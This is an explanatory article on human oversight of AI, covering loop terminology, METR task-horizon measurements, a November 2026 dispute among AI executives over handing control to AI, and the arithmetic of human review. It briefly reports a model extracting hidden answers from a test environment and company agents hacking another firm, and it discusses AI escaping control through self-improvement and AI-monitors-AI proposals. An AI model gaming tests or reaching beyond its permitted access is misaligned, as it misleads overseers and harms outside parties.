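# Human oversight and AI deployment: should people step aside as AI systems advance?

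## The ways humans can oversee an AI system, and what stepping aside means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise AI systems and have the authority to influence what those systems do. Examples include a doctor who checks a program's reading of a scan and a regulator who can order a company to withdraw a product. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, treats oversight as one safety layer within a larger risk management system, because people cannot catch every kind of fault.

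As AI systems improve, people increasingly disagree about how much of this supervision should continue. Some hold that human approval slows good systems down or makes their decisions worse, and that people should step aside for some or all decisions. Others respond that AI systems can be wrong or untrustworthy, that somebody must be accountable for harm, or that people have a right to govern themselves whether or not they do it well. The heads of several AI companies discussed the question publicly in November 2026. An argument that holds for medical diagnosis may not hold for governing a country. "Stepping aside" can also mean anything from no longer approving each decision to losing the ability to switch a system off.

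### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person must prevent accidents; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise the use of force; and machine learning, where people's responses serve as training data. Usage still varies between fields. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to settle it with a causal test of whether a decision can happen without the person.

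A bank might use an AI system to assess applications for personal loans. The system reads each applicant's income, debts and payment history, then produces a decision, a loan amount and an interest rate.

With a human in the loop, the decision takes effect only after a loan officer, whom Baum and Laux compare to a gate, approves it. The officer sees the application and the recommendation, can change the amount or reverse the decision, and can stop any loan by doing nothing.

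With a human on the loop, the system issues decisions by itself while the officer watches and can intervene. Suppose each decision waits an hour before it goes out. The officer sees a stream of decisions, or a selection that the software flags, and can alter or block any of them within the hour. If the officer is away, the decision still goes out. Baum and Laux call this role a switch.

With humans out of the loop, the applicant gets an answer in seconds, and nobody at the bank reviews it or can stop it before it goes out. Staff may see the case later in a monthly report, and may reverse a refusal if the applicant complains, but by then the applicant may have lost the chance to buy the car the loan was for.

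An approval rule and a veto rule can look much alike on a screen. Baum and Laux point to an influential scale of automation on which the computer acts only if a person approves at one level, and at the next gives the person a limited time to veto. The scale treats this difference as one more step in machine authority, but in the bank it determines what happens when the officer has too much to do. Applications pile up under an approval rule, while loans go out unread under a veto rule.

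The labels also apply to particular decisions, and one machine can combine several. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses a route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee real control. If a decision can't proceed without an officer's signature, the officer has a causal role in it even when they sign without reading. Baum and Laux therefore separate this role from effective oversight, which also requires information, ability and authority. They also distinguish between a person who forms a judgement independently of the machine and one who relies on the machine to form it. A loan officer who studies the file before looking at the recommendation supplies a second opinion. An officer who knows the applicant only through the system's summary is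 likely to repeat any errors in it.

### Giving up approval while keeping control

The bank can give up approving individual loans and keep its other powers. Its board sets the goal by deciding how much to lend, how much loss to accept, and which grounds for refusal to forbid. Its auditors can examine a month's decisions together, and its managers can switch the system off.

Baum and Laux call periodic review "asynchronous" oversight. A weekly audit of loan decisions, for example, can improve only later decisions. In what they call "anticipatory" oversight, people set limits before the system runs and revise them based on its results. They suggest that this may remain workable where AI systems act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to review their actions. They count both as forms of "human on the loop" oversight because a person can still correct the process. But nobody could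 have stopped the refusal of an individual applicant, so in the narrower sense of the term, people are out of the loop.

Banks already have controls of this sort. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture described banks adapting the rules they apply to their existing models. These include the "three lines of defence", in which the unit that uses a model, a separate risk department and the internal auditors each check it.

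Such controls have limits that approving each decision does not. A bad loan may take a year or more to default, and by then the system may have issued thousands like it. A wrong refusal is even harder to detect, because the bank never learns whether the person it turned away would have repaid. The off switch helps only if somebody notices the fault in time and the bank still has staff who can lend without the system.

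### Task automation, decision handoff and trust handoff

Task automation means letting an AI system carry out a bounded job whose goal people have set. A small example is software that copies figures from payslips into a loan form. A large one is a group of AI agents rebuilding a bank's entire lending software to its engineers' specification. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps by themselves.

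Decision handoff means letting AI systems make the actual decisions, even if a person still formally approves them. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation that doesn't look absurd at a glance has made a small handoff. A government would make a large one if its ministers signed the treaties and budgets that AI systems negotiated because they had found over the years that their objections never improved the result. The ministers could still refuse to sign, but the AI systems would in effect be running the country.

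Trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could do serious harm if they chose to, and relying on them not to. A programmer does this on a small scale by installing code from a model that could hide a security hole the programmer would never find. An AI company would do it on a large scale if its systems guarded its computers and designed the next generation of models, because its staff might be unable to regain control if those systems turned against them.

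Trusting an AI system is separate from letting it make decisions. A bank's board may be sure that its head of lending is honest and will obey orders, and still not want her to set policy, because she tolerates more risk than the board does. An AI system could likewise follow every order and still have priorities its owners would not want it to act on. A company's executives might also make every important decision themselves while the AI systems running their computers could lock them out. A promise to keep a human in the loop covers only who makes decisions, not how much harm the system could do.

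Trust handoff is the hardest of these terms to define. A firm's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, but few people would say that the shareholders have handed the firm over to them, because laws, incentives and the difficulty of coordinating make such joint action unlikely. Similarly, how much trust people place in AI depends on the checks around it and on whether many separate systems or many copies of one system do the work. The handoff may have no particular date.

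Handoffs also differ along several dimensions:

- Scale: who hands over. It may be one loan officer, a whole bank, a state or humanity.
- Scope: which decisions pass to the AI system. A bank might include small loans only, or its investments and hiring as well.
- Capability: how able the system is at the time. A weaker system does some work worse but is easier to check and less able to conceal a plan of its own, which is a reason to give a job to the weakest system that can do it well.
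- Reversibility: how easily people could take the decisions back. A bank that keeps its loan officers can return to them quickly, while one that has dismissed them must first hire and train new ones.
- Transparency: who knows about the handoff and its terms. A bank might tell its regulator that no person reads the applications and never tell the applicants.

### From Fitts's list to AI agents

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before today's AI systems. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, in a report on air navigation and traffic control, listed what each does best. They credited people with perception, improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement, and machines with speed, force, routine work and calculation. According to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, research on "function allocation",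 the division of work between people and machines, began with these 11 statements, which researchers still cite despite extensive criticism. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* discusses the criticism that the list is outdated because Fitts compared people with the "present-day machines" of 1951.

In many organisations, the machine now proposes and a person approves. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human". In the defence-surveillance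 case, national law rules out such a move for lethal decisions.

Agents make it harder to keep requiring human approval. A system that only recommends a loan needs somebody to act on the recommendation, whereas an agent can pay out the money itself. Johann Laux gave this as the reason people may move from being in the loop to being on it, speaking on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review will also become more common because it lets people oversee more work.

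### How long a task AI can do alone

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measurements of how much work an AI agent can complete without help. It contracts skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve, which one can write as

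p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the task lengths in the series as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that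 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The individual figures are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little data to set an upper bound. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite were meant to take 16 hours or more. METR called estimates above that length unreliable. METR (2026) also caught GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, extracting hidden answers from the test environment, and the model's estimate ran from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored this cheating.

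The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

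People disagree about how far any of this applies to ordinary work. METR designed most of its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the people it timed lacked the background an employee would have. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, since the trend survives reanalysis, but METR's tasks do differ from ordinary work, and METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone in October completed an estimated 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 23% and 13% in March. A model with a week-long horizon should pass far more than half of METR's four-hour tasks. The comparison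 is rough, since OpenAI measured itself and used different tasks.

AI models are still weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

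Even an accurate 50% horizon would be the wrong measure for a bank deciding whether to remove its loan officers, since no bank would accept a system that failed half the time. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

### The main positions

The positions below differ over which powers people should give up and why. Several are compatible. For example, someone could want an AI system to approve small loans on its own and also believe that only people should make laws.

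| Position | Reason | What people would keep | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove humans where they lower performance | The system alone makes better decisions than the system with a reviewer | Goals, audits and the off switch | Evidence that reviewers catch serious errors the system misses |
| Remove humans where delay costs more than error | Waiting for approval itself causes losses | Limits set in advance, audits and the off switch | Errors that are rare but very large or irreversible |
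| Keep humans for accountability | Somebody must answer to those whom a decision harms | Approval, or a real power to intervene | Reviewers who take the blame without having had control |
| Keep humans because people have a right to govern | Skill at deciding does not confer a right to bind others | Authority over decisions that bind others, however able the AI | A showing that people can validly authorise an AI system to govern them |
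| Hand over AI research under conditions | AI systems may come to do the research, including safety research, better than people can | The power to set the conditions and to refuse until the systems meet them | The lack of a reliable test of whether the systems deserve trust |
| Welcome AI successors | AI could carry on what is valuable about humanity, or improve on it | Possibly nothing | Doubt that the successors would have lives or aims of value, or a human claim to the future |

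## What the heads of AI companies said in November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all said that people should not hand society over to AI systems. They disagreed about whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, favoured doing so anyway, and about whether its rivals' talk of human control affected what those companies built.

### Altman and Wang

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke first. On a podcast early in the month, he described two ways AI could go badly wrong, according to TechRadar's *We can't get it back*. One person, company or country might become far too powerful, or people might "intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future" to much more capable systems and be unable to take it back. That month he also said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to "lose all agency and control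 and voice" to get it, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Altman called a gradual handover of control to AI a "terrible idea", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he wanted companies to guard against both deliberate and accidental transfers of control and to allow for competitive pressure. In October he had sounded more relaxed about risk, saying the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, 2026). The two views are compatible if people can recover from the bad things he had in mind, but nobody can be sure in advance which harms are recoverable.

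Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on 22 November. Two days earlier, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang took the proof as a sign that AI was now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field. He wrote that it still lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

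Wang then argued that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will soon automate it and improve themselves. He wrote that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or monitor. He found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, or unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. But he called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", he wrote.

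The step from mathematics to research is the weakest part of this argument. A computer can check a proof, but research also requires judging which questions are worth asking. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Wang also didn't explain how people would keep control of something he thought they probably couldn't control. He believed a good outcome was possible if the whole industry left its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he did not say whether Meta was also on that path.

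### What Axios reported

In the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. According to her sources, the view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems. Its proponents thought that once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. They gave the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer.

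Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions at the company. She described "a consensus" among "some employees" but did not say how many employees held the view or how senior they were. Her documentary evidence was a product-vision slide, several years old, that had emerged in a lawsuit. It described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide's author may have meant the phrase as a joke, and one slide is poor evidence of what a company plans to do years later.

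Her one named source for a wider pattern was Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus" and told her it was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them think a handover would be good. Someone who predicts that AI will take over most decisions may be warning against it.

The headline went further than the reporting. It referred to surrendering "human free will," which suggests the end of self-government, while the article referred to surrendering "some decision-making power," which could mean letting a car drive itself.

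### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a long post on X. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination".

Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy. Since ancient Greece and Rome, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes faster and more effective decisions than democracy. Even if they are right, speed does not justify giving up self-government, and he thought the same objection applied word for word to government by AI, according to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026). The claim that autocrats decide better can be disputed, but Amodei expects AI systems that really would decide better. His principle commits him to refusing to let them govern anyway,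 which may be a stricter position than he wants.

He accused Axios of confusing two ideas, as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of a longer Axios story, reports. One was surrendering free will to AI in the "grand sense of global governance". The other was that AI systems will do more tasks by themselves as they improve. On tasks his view was "mixed". He thought that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives, but he listed four reasons for restraint:

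- AI systems that build new AI models too autonomously could outrun people's ability to control them.
- Workers may need time to adapt, so companies may have to slow or stop some deployments.
- Researchers should be cautious about relying on AI for safety research, since the AI might not be trustworthy.
- People may want to keep doing some things themselves even when AI does them more efficiently.

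In the passages that news outlets quoted, Amodei disputed the view Axios attributed to him but did not deny that some of his employees held it. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei that rivals' slogans were empty, as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Elon Musk, who has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave people "like pet Labradors", reposted Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting".

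### Amodei's earlier remarks

AFP set two older remarks beside Amodei's denial and noted that he had not addressed them. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. The fuller quotation that Mills gives is about who would run laboratory research, not society. Amodei was describing how a professor supervises graduate students and said this could be reversed, so that "the AI systems will be the PIs" (principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects).

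The other remark came from a New York Times interview in February 2026. Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and added that society would need time to adapt. He was recommending that AI make real decisions. His remark fits his later distinction if he meant braking a car or adjusting a ventilator. But deciding which patient gets a scarce liver is also life-critical, and a country might reasonably want to settle that by public rules even if an AI system would save more lives. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

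Amodei's reply is harder to reconcile with two remarks that AFP did not mention. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested, as one possibility, a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He said that this could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. In February 2026 he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. That argument uses security to justify giving up human control over killing, but in November he wrote that security should never outweigh self-determination. He could answer that such weapons would protect self-government, but a state could justify handing many other decisions to AI in the same way.

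### Three hard cases for the distinction

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance works well at the extremes. Hardly anyone thinks a self-driving car governs its passengers, and an AI system with the powers of a parliament plainly would govern. Many of the decisions that governments and companies might hand over fall between these extremes.

Suppose a government lets an AI system decide claims for disability benefit by reading medical records and applying the eligibility rules. This task is less bounded than it looks, because a refusal binds the claimant, who can't take the claim to a competing government. The rules also contain phrases such as "unable to work", which somebody has to interpret. If a single system interpreted them strictly, it would cut benefits across the country without any legislator having voted for the cut, whereas a strict caseworker affects only the people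 whose files she handles.

If officials leave the interpretation of rules to the system, it is making policy. They could keep its work closer to a task by publishing how it interprets each rule and letting legislators change that interpretation.

Letting an AI system choose research priorities raises a different problem, because the system then sets the goals itself. A system that ranks molecules for a cancer drug works towards a goal people have set, but one that divides a public research budget between cancer, malaria and dementia decides how much each disease matters, and its choices affect which patients live. People may not see this as governing, because the system passes no laws. Inside an AI company, a system that chooses the next experiments could determine what the next model can do.

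Amodei wants limits on AI building AI because it could escape human control. That concern would weaken if researchers could show that the system was trustworthy, but an objection based on legitimacy would remain, because even a trustworthy system has no right to decide for the public which diseases matter most. His distinction doesn't settle which objection applies.

The hardest case is a prime minister who does whatever an AI system recommends but can still refuse, as can ministers who sign every treaty that AI systems negotiate for them. Amodei wants AI to play a related role for citizens, helping them understand policies, resolve disagreements and find common ground while they make the decisions.

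A prime minister who always follows her adviser's advice may still be in charge. She may have checked that the advice serves aims she chose, and she might reject it if it stopped doing so. Or she may no longer understand the questions well enough to notice. Her record would look the same either way. Her staff could find out which is true by asking her to write down her own view before she sees the advice, or by occasionally showing her a recommendation with a serious flaw. If she approves the flawed ones, the adviser is in effect making her decisions, even though she keeps all her legal power.

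The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a society-wide version of this. In remarks that Castro quotes, he said that within 5 to 20 years people might no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could keep all their democratic institutions and still be unable to use them to direct anything.

The distinction therefore rules out openly appointing an AI system to govern, but it doesn't stop governance from passing to AI one task at a time. For the cases in between, CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei wants governments, society, AI companies and individuals each to decide on AI autonomy, depending on the application. That suits somebody choosing whether to buy a self-driving car, but it helps a benefit claimant much less, because the claimant can't choose which system reads the file.

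### Slogans and products

Amodei accused unnamed rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat phrases such as "human control and agency", "without actually doing anything different in their products".

This is a largely fair description of the products. OpenAI sells agents that work with less and less supervision and uses them in its own research. In the summer, some of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since changed some of its practices. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at the DealBook Summit that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. But better security doesn't give OpenAI's customers any more control over what its agents decide.

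Wang defended Meta on 23 November in a second post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes at length. He cited a delay of several months to Meta's Muse model and a safety accord that Meta and its peers had signed. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all AI companies, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement. Such a split would be a difference between companies that an auditor could check, but so far it is a proposal, and Wang gave no figures for Meta.

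Amodei also weakens his charge that his rivals are insincere by saying that automating tasks and handing over governance are separate. If they are, a company can sell powerful automation and sincerely oppose a handover, as he says Anthropic does. If selling such products proved his rivals insincere, it would prove the same of Anthropic.

Anthropic's CEO conceded that the company's approach to automating tasks was not fundamentally different from other companies'. But he claimed that it had done the most to set real safeguards, citing its ban on using current models in autonomous weapons, according to Metro Libre's *El CEO de Anthropic rechaza que la IA deba sustituir la libre*. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The weapons ban is more than a slogan because it could cost the company sales, but it covers only current models.

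Anthropic's record on self-improvement is weaker. Amodei wrote that the company did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say how much autonomy would be too much. The company told investors in its filing for the stock-market listing that every new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next" and that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. This doesn't contradict Amodei's post, because people still supervise the work, but without a stated limit outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is close to breaking its own rule.

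Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the test to Amodei's favourite phrase, "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely, a journalist whose book criticises the race to build general AI, objects that companies ask the public how to adjust AI but never whether to build it. For example, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help rewrite the principles that guide Claude, but decided itself what to do with their answers.

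He also quotes a February podcast on which Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into those principles. Amodei added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow", which comes close to the argument for autocracy that he rejected in November. In September CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand his company over to the government. He said he was unsure, but favoured oversight or "joint governance" by several elected governments, which he said would take years.

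The quotations don't establish Lovely's conclusion that Amodei would never fully accept being subordinate to any government, and democracies don't normally vote on a product before a company develops it. But few companies say that their product could cause human extinction, and Amodei expects AI to change society faster than his plan for joint governance could take effect. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act.

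### Commercial interests

Everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). On the day of the Axios report, the share price fell below its first-day level, as Mills noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), though she does not claim that her report caused the fall. A newly listed company has good reason to deny quickly that it wants machines to rule people.

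OpenAI benefits if customers and politicians see Anthropic as the company that wants to give up control. Meta would benefit from a norm against spending heavily on AI self-improvement, because that norm would slow the leading companies most, and many in the industry see Anthropic as the leader. Microsoft and Musk's company SpaceX also develop AI.

The company heads also all face the same public. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of turning decisions over to AI was adding to a backlash against the technology. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". When opposing a handover is popular and requires nothing of a company, its statements of opposition are weak evidence of what it will do, and a published limit on its own research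 would be better evidence.

### The debate over "handoverism"

By early December, critics were calling plans to let AI systems take charge "handoverism". The blogger thezvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had disavowed what Ball called the silent consensus. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought that opposing a handover was easy in principle, but that organisations that handed more of themselves over to AI had tended to succeed, whatever their original goals.

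Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposed avoiding this by having people use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, with well-behaved systems staying far enough ahead of badly behaved ones to contain them. He thought this would fail at the current pace of progress unless there were a cap on how fast AI improves, and he did not know a good way to set one.

The blogger thinks no AI company has a better plan than hoping that people, with the help of wiser AI systems, will work something out later. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligent AI at all. His view goes further than the evidence supports, since Barak's proposal is incomplete but has not been refuted. Still, the executives' statements in November contained no plan that would answer him. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made a more modest request. It wants the government to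 require companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated, so that officials could see a handover while it was happening.

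## The accuracy argument: when a human check makes decisions worse

The heads of the AI companies argued mostly about who should govern. The case for removing people is stronger for single decisions, such as a diagnosis or a bail ruling, because researchers can often count the mistakes. It assumes that an AI system is more accurate than the people who check it, and that they can't reliably tell its errors from its correct answers. If both are true, reviewers will introduce more errors than they correct, and the results would be better if nobody checked.

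Almost any reviewer catches some errors, but she may overturn a larger number of correct decisions. Pointing out that reviewers catch errors therefore doesn't answer this argument.

### When review raises accuracy

Let a be the AI system's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right. Let f be the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and d the share of its errors that she corrects. After review, the right decisions are the correct answers she left alone plus the errors she fixed:

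joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review helps only if this is greater than a. That happens when the gain, (1 − a)d, exceeds the loss, af, or equivalently when

d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the system gives for each error. That number is nine for a system that is right 90% of the time, so a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn an error as to overturn a correct answer.

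Suppose a bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. A loan officer then corrects 30% of the errors, or 30 decisions, but overturns 5% of the correct decisions, or 45. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. If she overturned only 2% of the correct decisions, or 18, accuracy would rise to 91.2%.

The officer in the first case has some skill, since she is six times as likely to overturn an error as a correct answer. But that isn't enough, and the ratio she needs rises as the system becomes more accurate. At 99% accuracy, she would have to be 99 times as likely to break even. If she couldn't tell errors from correct answers at all, d would be no higher than f, and her review would do harm whenever the system was right more than half the time.

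The formula does not include the officer's accuracy when working alone. An officer who is less accurate than the system can still improve its decisions if she recognises some of its mistakes. A study showing that AI is more accurate than people is therefore not enough to show that people should stop checking it.

The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. In the first case, the officer corrects 30 errors but introduces 45, so her review is still worthwhile if an error she corrects would have done more than 1.5 times as much harm as one she introduces. If the system's errors are mostly loans that default and cost the bank $20,000 each, while the officer's are mostly refusals that lose $2,000 each in profit, the bank should keep her review.

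The bank can also have the officer check only some applications. Suppose the system can pick out 100 on which it is only 60% accurate. On those, the officer needs a ratio above 1.5 to improve accuracy, and hers is 6. If she reviews only them and performs as before, she corrects 12 errors and spoils 3 correct answers, and the bank's overall accuracy rises to 0.909. This works only if the system's uncertainty estimates are a good guide to its mistakes and the officer doesn't do much worse on hard cases.

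### Statistical rules against experts

Evidence that machines can outperform experts is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at forecasting outcomes such as which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the rules did at least as well. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only eight. A meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) found an advantage of similar size.

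*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested machine learning on bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial or hold them in jail. The researchers used records of more than 750,000 defendants to train and test a model that predicted who would fail to return to court, then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first. In the simulation, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

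All of these studies compare people with a formula, each working alone. They support the first premise of the accuracy argument but not the second, because nobody in them was reviewing a machine's answers.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (both differences are Hedges' g).

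The result depended heavily on whether the AI or the person was better alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, and where people were better, it did better than people alone by 0.46. One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers who could satisfy the formula will become scarcer as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

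Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real.

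In the newer analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This exploratory finding suggests that checking the AI's finished answer may be one of the less useful jobs to give a person.

### Doctors with and without AI

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where AI helps doctors. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine doctors followed 50.5% of guideline recommendations unaided and 70.0% after seeing an AI system's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors named the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. But researchers also have to test the AI alone to learn whether the doctor improves on it.

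*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which access to a chatbot made no significant difference to their scores, yet the chatbot by itself scored far higher than the doctors who worked without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap by customising GPT-4 to produce its own assessment of a case, compare it with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. They tested this system with 70 doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer exam-style questions, look at the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA, and then keep or change their own answer.

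| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial of 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |
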